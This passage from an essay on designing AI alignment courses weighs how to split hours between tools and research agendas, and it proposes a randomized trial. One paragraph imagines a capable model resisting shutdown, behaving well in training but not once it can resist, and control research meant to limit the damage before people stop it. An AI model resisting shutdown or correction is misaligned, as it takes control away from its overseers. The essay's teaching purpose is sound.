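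| Tools and two agendas | 24 hours of tools, then two agendas at 8 hours each | They can complete a small piece of work in each | They may take these two agendas for the whole field |
| Tools and one question | 28 hours of tools, then 12 hours on one question argued from three agendas | They see what the disagreement depends on and can test part of it | They miss most agendas, and the choice of question favours some views |

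Five hours is enough to read two or three papers on each agenda and discuss them, but hardly enough for an experiment. The survey would also be less complete than it looks, because it would cover only eight of the roughly 70 agendas in the shallow review. Some of the eight might be inactive within a few years. A future official could still learn a good deal from the survey, particularly if it covered the different goals that people call alignment.

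If a course spent eight hours on each of two agendas, participants could repeat a small published experiment. How much they learned about disagreement would depend on which agendas the designer chose. Interpretability and scalable oversight are complementary, so participants who studied that pair could gain useful skills without learning that other researchers think both will fail. Repeated correction and agent foundations would be a better pair for teaching disagreement, but more participants would struggle with one of them.

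The third design needs a question on which three agendas differ, such as whether developers could train a much more capable model to accept being switched off. A supporter of repeated correction would include shutdown requests in training, measure how often the model complies, and correct the failures. An agent foundations researcher would object that good behaviour in training does not show what the model will do once it can resist, and would want a scoring rule that provably gives it no reason to resist. A control researcher would plan for a refusal and try to limit the damage the model could do before people stopped it.

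Each of these could have three hours, which leaves three for comparison. Participants could spend one hour writing down what effect each side expects from clarifying the shutdown instruction, one running the test on an available model, and one arguing about what the result implies for more capable systems. They would probably agree about the test and disagree about its implications, which would show them which part of the dispute an experiment can settle.

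For people who want to become researchers, the third design seems best. It spends the most hours on tools, which should remain useful when agendas change, and it limits the comparison to a question on which the agendas conflict. This is an inference from economics, school algebra and the state of the field, not from results in alignment courses. The hours should also vary with the participants. The algebra experiments suggest that comparison is easier for people who already know one method, so professional machine learning engineers could skip half of the tools and debate a second question.

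Few economics departments have enough students for a trial that could detect a gain as small as the one at La Trobe, but BlueDot Impact's alignment courses probably have enough participants. BlueDot could randomly assign applicants to the second or third design, ask them all to assess an unfamiliar research proposal at the end, and have researchers from several agendas mark the assessments without knowing which course each person had taken.
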